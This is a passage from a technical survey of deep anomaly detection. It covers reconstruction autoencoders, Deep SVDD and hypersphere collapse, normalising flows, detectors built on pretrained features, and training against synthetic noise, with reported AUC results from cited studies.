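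Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) found the same effect in a nonlinear autoencoder, which had low errors in the gaps between eight Gaussian clusters (*Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*). They then trained autoencoders on nine of the ten MNIST digits and tested them on the tenth. The average AUC was 0.677, but it fell to 0.131 when the missing digit was 1, so the detector usually rated a 1 as more normal than the digits it had trained on. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the network can assemble a missing digit from parts of the others, as when a 4 laid over a 7 looks like a 9.

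The explanation based on shared low-level features also applies when the anomalies come from a different dataset. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) studied variational autoencoders (VAEs), whose codes are random and should follow a fixed distribution. A hierarchical VAE has several levels of code, from fine detail to overall content. One trained on pictures of clothes rebuilt handwritten digits about as well as clothes. When they kept only the higher levels of the input's code and let the model fill in the lower ones, the rebuilt digits looked more like clothes. The lower levels had apparently learned edges and strokes that are useful for almost any image.

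This would also explain why autoencoders accept very simple images. Yoon and colleagues trained one on the photographs in CIFAR-10, and it almost always gave plain grey images lower scores than photographs (an AUC of 0.006), though it detected random noise perfectly.

### Memory modules

*Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) adds a memory of typical normal codes between the encoder and the decoder. The network compares an input's code with each stored item, converts the similarities into positive weights that sum to 1, and sets small weights to zero. The decoder receives the weighted average of the remaining items instead of the original code. An autoencoder whose memory holds codes for 5s therefore tends to rebuild a 9 as a 5, which produces a large error.

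The weighted average always lies within the range of the stored items, so the decoder's output is bounded and the accepted region is closed. The average can still blend items from different clusters, so the network discards small weights. When Gong and colleagues treated each class of two image datasets as normal in turn, the memory raised the average AUC from 0.962 to 0.975 on MNIST and from 0.571 to 0.609 on CIFAR-10. For video, it added only 0.0004 seconds per frame.

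The main drawback is that the network also rebuilds unfamiliar normal inputs less accurately, as both Yoon and colleagues and Bouman and Heskes point out. This may explain some poor results on medical images. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, adding the memory raised the AUC from 0.675 to 0.696 on the RSNA X-rays but lowered it from 0.826 to 0.639 on BraTS2021. A plain autoencoder with a well-chosen code size did better than the one with memory on all four datasets.

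### Distance between codes

The input (1,000, 1,000) has no reconstruction error, but its code is very unusual. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, therefore add a second term to the score. For a code z, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ over the training codes, the Mahalanobis distance is

D(z) = √((z − μ) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)ᵀ)

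When the code is a single number, its Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The codes on the diagonal have a standard deviation of 0.41, so (1,000, 1,000) is about 3,460 standard deviations away. Denouden and colleagues divide the distance and the reconstruction error each by its standard deviation on held-out normal data, then add the results. For PCA, this combined score grows in every direction away from the mean, so the accepted region is bounded.

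They trained autoencoders on one MNIST digit at a time and treated the other digits as anomalies. The combined score raised the AUC for eight of the ten digits, for example from 0.861 to 0.912 for the digit 3. For the digit 5, the AUC fell from 0.920 to 0.802.

The extra term takes little compute, but it assumes that the normal codes form a single cloud. If they cluster around −5 and 5, the term treats a code of 0 as perfectly typical because it lies at the mean. A nonlinear encoder can also give an anomaly the same code as a normal input, which is why Bouman and Heskes consider distances between codes unreliable.

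### Normalised autoencoders

Yoon and colleagues instead change the training so that a low error in one place has a cost elsewhere. Their normalised autoencoder treats the reconstruction error as the energy of a probability distribution:

p(x) = exp(−s(x)/T)/Ω

Here T is a constant called the temperature, and Ω is the integral of exp(−s(x)/T) over all inputs. Dividing by Ω makes the total probability 1. PCA on the diagonal data could not satisfy this equation, because its error is zero along an infinite line and small in the strip around it, so the integral is infinite.

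To increase the probability of the training data, each training step lowers the reconstruction error on normal inputs and raises it on samples drawn from the model's own distribution. These samples tend to come from regions where the error is low, including any where the network reconstructs anomalies. The program finds these samples by repeatedly moving a point towards lower error and adding noise.

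| Normal data and anomalies | AUC, plain autoencoder | AUC, normalised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Nine MNIST digits, tenth held out (average) | 0.677 | 0.955 |
| MNIST digits except 1, tested on 1 | 0.131 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, house numbers | 0.175 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, plain grey images | 0.006 | 0.963 |

The improvement is large but depends on good sampling. Yoon and colleagues start the search from images that the decoder can produce. When they started it from training images, a common shortcut, the average AUC on MNIST was only 0.679. They also had to train the network as an ordinary autoencoder first to get good results on images.

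In a harder test from particle physics, *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) reports on autoencoders trained on simulated jets (sprays of particles) from collisions that produce top quarks. The anomalies were jets containing hypothetical dark matter particles. Each jet had eight features, and the plain autoencoder had an AUC close to 0.5 with any bottleneck from two to six numbers. The AUC had risen early in training and then fallen as the network learned to rebuild anomalies too. Plain autoencoders also tend to detect only anomalies that are more complex than the normal data, a weakness called complexity bias.

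The normalised autoencoder's loss can fall indefinitely if the error on the generated samples keeps growing, and training eventually diverged. A modified loss prevented this, but after about 4,000 passes through the data the low-error region began to spread beyond the normal jets. This could not be detected from the average errors on real and generated samples, which stayed equal. It was detectable only from the AUC, which requires labelled anomalies to compute.

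The CMS Collaboration found a warning sign of falling AUC that can be calculated from normal data alone. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another, rose when the AUC began to fall. Training the network to minimise this distance directly was stable and matched or beat the best normalised autoencoders. It also reduced the complexity bias, so a network trained this way on the dark matter jets recognised top quark jets as anomalies. Calculating the distance took about 90% of the time for each training batch, and training could be up to ten times slower, although scoring new inputs takes no longer than before. The estimate also converges slowly in many dimensions. At the theoretical rate, halving its error with eight features takes 256 times as much data, so images would need an approximation.

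### Recent tests

Reconstruction works well in some applications. In Wilkie and colleagues' tests on network traffic, the autoencoder had a higher average AUC on 11 attack types than the one-class SVM. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, also includes an autoencoder but warns against reading its reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

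Results on damaged photographs are much worse. Yamaç and colleagues trained detectors on high-quality images and tested whether they could recognise degraded ones. Their own method, push-pull training, disturbs a normal image and trains the network to produce an output close to the clean image and far from the disturbed one. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the test settings for each kind of damage.

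| Damage | Plain autoencoder | VAE | Push-pull autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.568 | 0.133 | 0.889 |
| Rain | 0.440 | 0.791 | 0.946 |
| Underwater | 0.295 | 0.449 | 0.967 |
| All 16 settings | 0.504 | 0.452 | 0.929 |

The plain autoencoder rebuilt clean and heavily blurred images almost equally well, with hardly any error, which is what the identity shortcut would produce. The VAE, by contrast, could not reproduce fine detail, so its squared error was nearly nine times lower on the most heavily blurred images than on clean ones, and the blurred images scored as more normal.

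Push-pull training used artificial blur, noise and compression, so the blur results partly test a kind of damage used in training. The results on rain and underwater images are stronger evidence because training included neither. Yamaç and colleagues' guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of the disturbances they sampled. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10 with one class as normal, where push-pull training reached an average AUC of 0.713, against 0.696 for the best earlier method in the comparison. To get that result, Yamaç and colleagues used some labelled anomalies to choose which version of each trained network to keep.

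## Deep one-class networks

An autoencoder is trained to copy its input, which relates only indirectly to detecting anomalies. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) proposed Deep SVDD, a method that trains a network specifically for detection. The network learns to map normal data close to a fixed point, and the distance from that point is the anomaly score. Kernel SVDD also encloses normal data in a small sphere, but it keeps the map fixed and searches for the best centre instead.

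### Objectives and training

The network φ turns an input x into a vector of features φ(x), and c is the centre. Given n normal inputs, the one-class version of Deep SVDD solves

minimise (1/n) Σ ‖φ(x_i) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖W_l‖²

The first sum gives the average squared distance from the centre. The second penalises large weights by adding up their squares across all layers. Ruff and colleagues set λ to one millionth, so this penalty has little effect. The anomaly score is s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖².

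The soft-boundary version also has a radius R, and it lets some training inputs stay outside the sphere:

minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σ max(0, ‖φ(x_i) − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2) Σ ‖W_l‖²

As in kernel SVDD, ν is an upper limit on the share of training points counted as outliers. For a given network, the best radius R leaves about that share outside the sphere. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *LBL* that the software therefore ranks the distances and sets R to the appropriate quantile.

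Training has four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on the normal data, and use its encoder as the starting network.
2. Run normal data through this network once, and fix c at the mean of the resulting features.
3. Take a batch of normal inputs, compute the loss, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
4. Repeat step 3 until the loss stops falling. In the soft-boundary version, update R every few passes through the data.

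In the original experiments, each batch had 200 images, and training took 250 passes. The trained detector consists of the weights, the centre and, if used, the radius, so it does not have to store training data or compare each new input with thousands of support vectors.

### Hypersphere collapse

Neither objective can fall below zero. A network that maps every input to c makes every distance zero, so it is optimal apart from the penalty on the weights. But it cannot distinguish anomalies from normal inputs, because it gives them all the same score, and its AUC is 0.5. Ruff and colleagues call this failure hypersphere collapse and prove that a network can reach it in several ways.

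If training can move the centre c, it can reduce the whole objective to zero, including the penalty on the weights. When all the weights are zero, the network gives the same output c₀ for every input, so setting c = c₀ makes every distance to the centre zero as well.

Fixing the centre doesn't help if the network has bias terms. Suppose its last layer computes φ(x) = Wh(x) + b, where h(x) is the output of the layers before it. With W = 0 and b = c, the network outputs c for every input. A bias in an earlier layer can have the same effect, because it gives the later layers a constant from which they can compute c.

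A bounded unit such as a sigmoid can act as a bias. If some feature is at least 0.1 in every input, a sigmoid unit that multiplies it by 100 and ignores the other features always outputs more than 0.9999. The next layer can use this nearly constant output as a bias.

Deep SVDD therefore uses a fixed centre that differs from the output of the all-zero network, leaves out all biases, and uses only units with no nonzero upper or lower bound, such as ReLUs, because a unit held at a nonzero bound could act as a bias. These restrictions make collapse harder but do not rule it out. For example, if one pixel has the same nonzero value in every training image, the network can use it as a bias.

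### Penalties against collapse

Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) worried that removing biases would lead to worse features. In *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, they restored the biases and tried two penalties that discourage collapse.

The variance penalty is max(0, d − v), where v is the average variance of the features within a batch. It applies only when v is below the threshold d, which starts at 0.1 and drops by a factor of ten every three passes. The penalty keeps the features spread out early in training, and lowering d lets the sphere shrink later.

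The noise penalty gives each input several random binary labels, redrawn at every training step, and an extra layer is trained to predict them from the features. The layer cannot learn to predict random labels, but each training step should push apart the features of inputs with different labels.

They tested these penalties on photographs (VOC2012 and CIFAR-10) and paintings (WikiArt). The anomalies were copies of normal images with random coloured strokes drawn on them. The table gives the AUC for the one-class objective, using the thicker of two stroke widths for VOC2012 and WikiArt.

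| Version of Deep SVDD | VOC2012 | WikiArt | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biases | 0.702 | 0.840 | 0.857 |
| Biases, no penalty | 0.765 | 0.834 | 0.851 |
| Biases and noise penalty | 0.788 | 0.842 | 0.913 |
| Biases and variance penalty | 0.808 | 0.785 | 0.860 |

The noise penalty never made results worse, but the variance penalty lowered the AUC on paintings. Restoring the biases without any penalty did little harm here, partly because Chong and colleagues trained at a low learning rate and kept the version of each network that did best on a validation set containing labelled anomalies.

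At learning rates 10 or 100 times higher, networks trained with either penalty collapsed to a single point, as did the standard version without biases. One reason may be that each penalty's weight adapts to the main loss, so the penalty fades as the features approach the centre. A fixed variance threshold prevented collapse but severely hindered learning.

*Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists collapse first among the weaknesses of Deep SVDD. Its method uses a few labelled anomalies and trains the network to push them outside a second, larger sphere with the same centre. The detection threshold lies between the two spheres, so it stays above zero even if the inner sphere shrinks to a point.

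### Partial collapse

A network can avoid total collapse and still ignore differences that matter. Suppose normal inputs have two independent features. The first has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A linear network with one output and no bias computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the centre is 1. The average squared distance from the output to the centre is smallest when w₁ is about 0.99 and w₂ is 0, so the network ignores the second feature.

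| Input | Anomaly score |
|---|---|
| Normal data, on average | 0.01 |
| (2, 0) | 0.96 |
| (1, 1,000) | 0.0001 |

The network ignores the second feature because that feature varies so much in the normal data. It therefore accepts an infinite strip of inputs, as PCA does, however small the sphere in feature space is.

Larger networks also discard information. The Deep SVDD network for MNIST reduces 784 pixels to 32 features. The network is piecewise linear, so within each linear region an image can change in at least 752 independent directions without affecting its score.

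The scores can even rank inputs in the wrong order. In *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025) take normal data from a standard Gaussian in d > 2 dimensions and construct a map that sends each input x to a point at distance 1/(α‖x‖) from the centre. The loss is the average squared distance, 1/(α²(d − 2)), which approaches zero as α increases. Yet inputs further from the mean, which are rarer, land closer to the centre and so get lower anomaly scores.

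In three dimensions, the best region that holds 95% of this normal data is a ball of radius 2.80 around the mean. With the reversed map, a threshold that accepts 95% of normal data accepts everything more than 0.59 from the mean, however far away. The proof omits the weight penalty and shows only that this failure can occur at low loss, not that training usually produces it. But when Abu Zaid and colleagues trained Deep SVDD on a mixture of two Gaussians, the distance from the centre did not reliably track the true density.

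### Uniformly scaling flows

Abu Zaid and colleagues' remedy is a kind of normalising flow, which is an invertible network that turns the data distribution into a simple one, usually a Gaussian. It has as many outputs as inputs and gives each input a density:

p(x) = |det J(x)| p_B(φ(x))

Here p_B is the density of the simple distribution, and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of φ at x. The factor |det J(x)| tells how much the network stretches or shrinks volumes near x. In a uniformly scaling flow, it has the same value D everywhere. If the simple distribution is a Gaussian centred on c with a variance of ½ in every direction, then

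−ln p(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖² − ln D + constant

Maximising the likelihood of the training data is therefore the same as minimising the Deep SVDD loss with its weight penalty replaced by −ln D.

The new term rules out collapse. Suppose there is a single feature, φ(x) = ax, the centre is 0, and the normal data have mean 0 and variance 1. The Deep SVDD loss is then a², which is smallest at a = 0, where every input maps to the centre. The flow's loss, leaving out the constant, is a² − ln a. It has a minimum of 0.85 at a = 0.71, rises to 4.6 at a = 0.01, and grows without limit as a approaches zero.

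A typical flow includes many additive coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, keeps x₁, and replaces x₂ with x₂ + f(x₁), where f can be any neural network. Subtracting f(x₁) reverses the step, and the layer preserves volume.

The constant D also prevents the reversed scores described above, because inputs further from the centre always have a lower estimated density. The accepted region is also closed, because the inverse of the flow is continuous and maps a sphere in feature space to a bounded region of inputs. The volume of that region is the sphere's volume divided by D. The region can still be in the wrong place if the flow estimates the density badly.

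*OneFlow* (2020) and *Flow-based SVDD for anomaly detection* (2021) had already used flows to prevent collapse, but they minimised the size of a sphere instead of maximising the likelihood. Abu Zaid and colleagues also tested whether a constant D improves existing detectors. They took three detectors that apply flows to features from pretrained image networks and replaced the flows with uniformly scaling ones. The table gives the average AUC on MVTec and VisA, another set of product photographs.

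| Detector | MVTec, original flow | MVTec, uniformly scaling | VisA, original flow | VisA, uniformly scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastFlow | 0.913 | 0.910 | 0.880 | 0.877 |
| U-Flow | 0.927 | 0.945 | 0.846 | 0.856 |
| CFlow | 0.725 | 0.908 | 0.825 | 0.884 |

The results also varied less between runs. For CFlow on MVTec, the standard deviation fell from 0.128 to 0.011, and much of its improvement therefore came from avoiding failed runs. Detection got worse on some products, and CFlow's AUC on metal grids fell from 0.977 to 0.721. Abu Zaid and colleagues did not tune the detectors, so all the figures are below the best published ones.

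A flow must keep as many dimensions as its input has, so it cannot discard irrelevant ones. Abu Zaid and colleagues put a variational autoencoder before the flow to compress the data, but the guarantees then apply only to the compressed codes. This combination did not perform as well as the specialised detectors.

### Several kinds of normal data

When the normal class contains several kinds of example, a single sphere must cover the gaps between their clusters, as in kernel SVDD. A network can avoid the gaps by mapping every kind to the same place, but then it has to discard the differences between them, which may also be needed to detect anomalies.

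Park, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *What Is Wrong with One-Class Anomaly Detection?*, tested this by grouping MNIST digits by shape, training on one group at a time and treating the other digits as anomalies. Their method, CLAD, clusters the normal images and trains a classifier to predict which cluster an image belongs to. CLAD labels an image an anomaly if the classifier assigns it low confidence for every cluster. The table gives the AUC.

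| Normal data | Deep SVDD | CLAD |
|---|---|---|
| One digit (average of ten tests) | 0.948 | 0.910 |
| 0, 3 and 8 | 0.817 | 0.940 |
| 1, 4 and 7 | 0.822 | 0.961 |
| 2, 5, 6 and 9 | 0.697 | 0.926 |

Deep SVDD did better than CLAD on a single digit but much worse on a group of digits. On German traffic signs, however, Deep SVDD outperformed CLAD on three of the six groups, including the largest, with 15 kinds of warning sign (0.734 against 0.649). These warning signs are all triangles with red borders, so the network may have learned features they share. CLAD also relies on a classifier's confidence, which can be very high for inputs far from the training data.

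Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, use one sphere per kind of normal data. Their method, IMHD-AD, requires a label for the kind of each normal input but no anomalies. For sphere k, with centre c_k and radius R_k, the score is

s_k(x) = ‖φ(x) − c_k‖² − R_k²

which is negative inside the sphere. The loss for each sphere has three parts:

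R_k² + (1/ν) × (average of max(0, s_k) over inputs of kind k) + (1/μ) × (average of max(0, −s_k) over normal inputs of other kinds)

These terms shrink the sphere, pull inputs of its own kind inside and push inputs of other kinds out. Training adjusts the network, the centres and the radii together, with the usual penalty on the weights. The centres must lie at distance 1 from the origin. The anomaly score of a new input is its lowest s_k, so the detector accepts the input if it falls inside any sphere.

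The comparison included DMSVDD, which fits several spheres without labels, and DeepMAD, which uses labels to separate the kinds of normal data but does not learn a radius for each. The table shows the reported AUC averaged over five pairs of normal classes. For each pair, the other eight classes in the dataset were treated as anomalies.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
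| Deep SVDD | 0.915 | 0.846 | 0.521 |
| DMSVDD | 0.911 | 0.805 | 0.698 |
| DeepMAD | 0.926 | 0.803 | 0.700 |
| IMHD-AD | 0.968 | 0.967 | 0.903 |

The combination of several spheres and labels in IMHD-AD seems to matter, though all its results come from a single random seed. DMSVDD also used several spheres, but it did worse than Deep SVDD on Fashion-MNIST and no better on MNIST. DeepMAD also had labels, so labels alone do not explain IMHD-AD's improvement.

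Yang and colleagues also found partial collapse in their own method. They trained it on four normal clusters in the plane and tested it on an arc-shaped anomaly class near one of them. A linear network largely preserved the layout of the data and kept the arc apart from the normal clusters. A deeper network reduced the average radius of the spheres from 0.644 to 0.289 and classified the four normal clusters with 97% accuracy. But it also moved the anomalies towards the spheres, and its AUC was only 0.578. With normal data alone, the smaller spheres and high accuracy would have looked like an improvement.

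### Simple rules on pretrained features

In image and text applications, simpler detectors have displaced much of the work on deep one-class networks. They take features from a large network pretrained on a huge general dataset, leave its weights unchanged, and apply an older rule such as nearest neighbours. Because the features are fixed, fitting the detector cannot make them collapse to a single point.

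*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) sets out a common version for images. The pretrained network DINOv2 divides each image into patches and gives each patch a feature vector. The detector stores the vectors of all patches from a few normal images. It scores each patch p of a new image by its distance to the most similar stored patch q:

s(p) = min over q of (1 − cos(p, q))

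cos(p, q) is the cosine of the angle between the vectors p and q. A patch identical to a stored one scores 0, and one at 60 degrees to its nearest match scores 0.5. The patch scores also show where the defect is in the image.

Such features can work with very little normal data. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) trains a small network on features from the newer DINOv3 and reports an AUC of 0.961 on MVTec from a single normal image per product. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* reports AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95 for its detectors, which were trained on the full training sets but in most cases used older features. The pretrained network can also be small. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) builds a detector for factory equipment on the smallest DINOv3 transformer, which has 21 million parameters. The transformer's weights never change,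 so the features of earlier products stay the same when the detector learns a new one.

*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) tested a range of detectors on text features from older language models, open models such as LLaMA-3, and OpenAI's embedding models. On features from large language models, deep detectors did no better than k-NN and one-class SVMs. Feature quality affected performance far more than the choice of detector.

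*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language model safety. Its detector learns the distribution of acceptable prompts in a text feature space and flags prompts that deviate from it. The detector trains on no harmful examples, yet the paper reports state-of-the-art results on 18 benchmarks of toxicity, jailbreaks and similar harms, with up to 40 times fewer false alarms than specialised safety models. A version trained only on safe English text also worked in more than 14 languages.

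### Differences missing from the features

No rule can detect an anomaly whose features match those of normal data, as with the altered images of a 3. Pretrained features best represent the differences that mattered in their original training. Wang and colleagues note that features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, can reach 92% on CIFAR-10 without further training. They consider this predictable because ImageNet is the larger and more advanced dataset, and they warn that the approach does not carry over to some kinds of data, such as one-dimensional signals.

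Chong and colleagues found that the same features can help detect one kind of anomaly but make another harder to detect. They compared raw pixels, compressed with PCA, with features from ResNet-18, a pretrained image network. Their Deep SVDD network started from the same ResNet-18 but adjusted its weights during training. In the first column, one CIFAR-10 class is normal and the others are anomalies. In the last column, the anomalies are photographs cut into an 8 × 8 grid with the pieces shuffled.

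| Detector | CIFAR-10, other classes | CIFAR-10, strokes | VOC2012, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM, pixels | 0.616 | 0.536 | 0.598 |
| One-class SVM, pretrained features | 0.753 | 0.667 | 0.529 |
| Isolation forest, pixels | 0.545 | 0.641 | 0.828 |
| Isolation forest, pretrained features | 0.692 | 0.509 | 0.308 |
| Deep SVDD, adjusted features | 0.679 | 0.857 | 0.806 |

Pretrained features improved both older methods when the anomalies were different objects, but made both worse when the anomalies were shuffled photographs. The isolation forest usually scored the shuffled images as more normal than the intact ones. Chong and colleagues attribute this partly to a pooling layer, which summarises each feature over an area and so discards information about its position. Removing this layer generally improved both methods.

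Newer features also work poorly on some data. *Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture* (2025) tested a nearest-neighbour detector that used DINOv2 features to compare medical scans with one normal image. The Dice score measures the overlap between the flagged area and the true lesion, and a perfect score is 100%. With the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate on normal data, the detector scored 37% on brain scans and 40% on retinal scans, but only 8% on abdominal scans. Smaller lesions or more varied anatomy in the abdominal scans may explain part of the difference.

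The choice of layer also affects performance. In *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors*, layer 10 of DINOv3 gave the best results on MVTec, while layers 6 and 12 did worse. Choosing a layer by comparing detection results requires labelled defects.

Fine-tuning the pretrained network on the normal data can recover differences that its original features miss, as Deep SVDD's results on strokes suggest, but it also makes collapse possible again. PANDA, which Wang and colleagues describe, fine-tunes a pretrained network with a one-class loss and penalizes changes to its original weights, with larger penalties for weights that were more important in the original training.

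## Training against synthetic anomalies

Hypersphere collapse, in which a network maps every input to the same point, increases the training loss if training includes a second class to reject. A one-class user has no anomalies for that class and has to generate them. A long-standing method is to scatter random points over the input space, label them abnormal, and train an ordinary classifier to separate them from normal data. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, proved that the best possible classifier for this task accepts exactly a density level set.

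### Why noise gives a level set

Suppose that normal data have density p(x), and that the noise is spread evenly over a box. The noise density u is then 1 divided by the volume of the box. If a share r of the training points are normal and the rest are noise, the chance that a training point at x is normal is

P(normal | x) = r p(x)/(r p(x) + (1 − r)u)

A classifier makes the fewest errors if it accepts x whenever this chance is above one half. That happens when r p(x) > (1 − r)u, which rearranges to

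p(x) > τ, with τ = u(1 − r)/r

The accepted region is therefore the density level set with threshold τ. The classifier only has to determine whether the density at a point is above or below τ, not estimate its value.

The size of the box and the amount of noise determine how tight the boundary is. For the standard Gaussian from the first section, the level set that holds 95% of the normal data runs from −1.96 to 1.96 and has a threshold of 0.058. Noise spread evenly between −10 and 10 has a density of 0.05, so learning this level set requires an r of 0.46, or about 117 noise points for every 100 normal ones. With equal numbers of each, the threshold is 0.05 and the region runs from −2.04 to 2.04. Spreading the same number of noise points between −1,000 and 1,000 lowers the threshold to 0.0005 and widens the region to −3.66 to 3.66.

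A real classifier only approximates this rule. Suppose its accepted region differs from the level set on some set of points E. Its error rate then exceeds the lowest possible one by

∫_E |2P(normal | x) − 1| dP(x)

where the integral runs over the mixture of normal data and noise. A mistake costs little where the two classes are almost equally likely and a lot where one of them dominates. As long as the density has no flat stretch at the threshold, this excess error shrinks to zero exactly when the volume of E does. Steinwart and colleagues also prove that an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, trained this way with suitable settings, approaches the level set as the data grow.

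The error rate also helps with tuning, because the share of fresh noise points that a classifier accepts measures the volume of its accepted region. Steinwart and colleagues used it to choose the settings of four detectors, including the kernel width of a one-class SVM. They compared the detectors on 16 months of traffic from one computer, with 12 features for each hour. A mixture of Gaussians and the SVM trained against noise both had much lower error than the one-class SVM at nearly every threshold. However, this error counts uniform noise as the anomalies, and Steinwart and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may penalise the one-class SVM, which is not trained on noise.

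The proof does not cover negatives generated in some other way, and Steinwart and colleagues warn that these can lead to poor results. If the negatives have a density u(x) that varies from place to place, the best classifier accepts x when

p(x)/u(x) > (1 − r)/r

A classifier trained against synthetic anomalies accepts inputs that are common among normal data relative to the synthetic anomalies. It therefore accepts an input that is rare among normal data if that input is even rarer among the synthetic anomalies.

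### Noise in many dimensions

Uniform noise works well in one or two dimensions, where many points land near the boundary. But if the box has 20 dimensions and the normal data fill half of each side, the normal region takes up (1/2)²⁰ of the volume, so about one noise point in a million lands in it.

This leaves the position of the boundary almost undetermined. A region with sides 20% longer than the correct ones has 38 times the volume but covers only 1/27,000 of the box. It has about a 70% chance of containing none of 10,000 noise points, in which case the classifier has no training error to correct.

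A classifier can also learn to ignore some features entirely. In this example, a noise point has about half of its 20 features outside the normal range, so a classifier can recognise noise without checking all of them. A classifier that checks only 10 features accepts one noise point in 1,024 as normal. Its error rate is close to zero, but it misses every anomaly that differs from normal data only in the other 10 features.

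### How much data the guarantee needs

Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, derived a convergence rate for ReLU networks trained on normal data, known anomalies and uniform noise. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the excess error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−a(q + 1)/(d + a(q + 2)))

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the size of the smallest of the three training groups.
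- d is the number of features.
- a measures how smoothly P(normal | x) changes with x. With a = 1, it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved, and a larger a means a smoother function.
- q measures how rarely P(normal | x) is close to one half, where classification is hardest. The share of points within t of one half is at most proportional to t^q.

In the Gaussian example, q is 1 because the density crosses the threshold at a steady slope. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (Zhou, Lau and colleagues, 2024) proves the same rate for training on only normal data and noise.

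With a = q = 1, the exponent is −2/(d + 3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, halving the bound takes 2^((d + 3)/2) times as much data:

| Features | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 times as much |
| 10 | 91 times as much |
| 20 | 2,900 times as much |
| 100 | 3 × 10¹⁵ times as much |

The bound on the volume of the misclassified region shrinks even more slowly. Halving that takes 32 times as much data with two features.

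This rate matches a known lower limit, so no method can achieve a better one in the worst case. Some cases are easier. If P(normal | x) is extremely smooth, with a = 100, halving the bound with 100 features takes only four times as much data. Real features also tend to depend on one another, so the effective number of dimensions is probably smaller than d.

The smallest group limits the rate, so it helps to have at least as many noise points as normal ones, but adding more beyond that doesn't help. Zhou and colleagues checked this on the NSL-KDD dataset of network connections. With equal numbers, their network had an AUPR of 0.907 for denial-of-service attacks and 0.937 for probes. With 30 noise points for every normal one, these fell to 0.799 and 0.733. If training also includes known anomalies and there are only 50 of them, n stays at 50 however much normal data the user collects.

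The theorem also applies to the network with the lowest training loss in a particular family, but training may not find that network. Zhou and colleagues' first network had 27 layers and did no better than guessing, and they had to reduce it to three layers. Lau and colleagues calculate that a network for NSL-KDD, which has 119 features, would need layers wider than 10⁵¹ units to satisfy the theorem, but they used 678 units.

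### From noise to real attacks

As Zhou and colleagues added training data, their network separated normal traffic from noise more accurately, but its accuracy fell on two of the four types of real attack in NSL-KDD. They suggest that the network had learned what makes traffic look realistic. Real attacks also look realistic, so the network classified many of them as normal.

Zhou and colleagues fixed much of this by raising the network's acceptance threshold until it rejected 5% of held-out normal traffic. Accuracy on all four attack types then rose with more data. The correction works because the network still scored most attacks lower than normal traffic. The table compares detectors by AUPR, with attacks as the positive class. All of them were trained without real attacks.

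| Detector | Denial of service | Probe | Privilege | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.431 | 0.197 | 0.007 | 0.218 |
| Network trained against noise | 0.907 | 0.937 | 0.028 | 0.389 |
| One-class SVM | 0.802 | 0.687 | 0.025 | 0.262 |
| Isolation forest | 0.942 | 0.923 | 0.045 | 0.398 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.860 | 0.848 | 0.019 | 0.515 |

The network was competitive, but the isolation forest beat it on three of the four types. The one-class SVM's results may be unreliable, because it scored 0.025 on privilege attacks here but 0.382 in Lau, Seck and colleagues' tests on the same dataset.

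On Kitsune, a newer traffic dataset with 115 features, training against noise had a clearer advantage on some difficult attacks. For fuzzing, which sends a device many random commands, the network's AUPR was 0.582, compared with 0.348 for guessing and about 0.25 for the one-class SVM, isolation forest and Deep SVDD. Uniform noise can therefore be useful with over 100 features, even though hardly any of it falls near the normal data.

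### Other sources of negatives

Since most uniform noise is too easy to reject, several methods use negatives closer to the boundary. DROCC, one of the methods in Lau and colleagues' tests, creates them adversarially. It moves a normal input to a nearby point, at least a set distance away, that the current network still classifies as normal, then trains the network to reject that point. The negatives follow the boundary as it changes during training, but the distance is hard to choose. If 0 and 1 are both normal values and the search can move a point by 1, a negative that starts at 0 can land exactly on 1.

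Some normal inputs can also serve as negatives. *One-Class Feature Learning Using Intra-Class Splitting* (Schlachter, Liao and Yang, 2018) trains an autoencoder on normal images and labels the 10% that it reconstructs worst as atypical. Further training pulls the codes of typical images together and pushes those of atypical images away. A one-class SVM then draws the boundary around the resulting codes. The table gives the balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on normal images and on anomalies, so guessing scores 50%.

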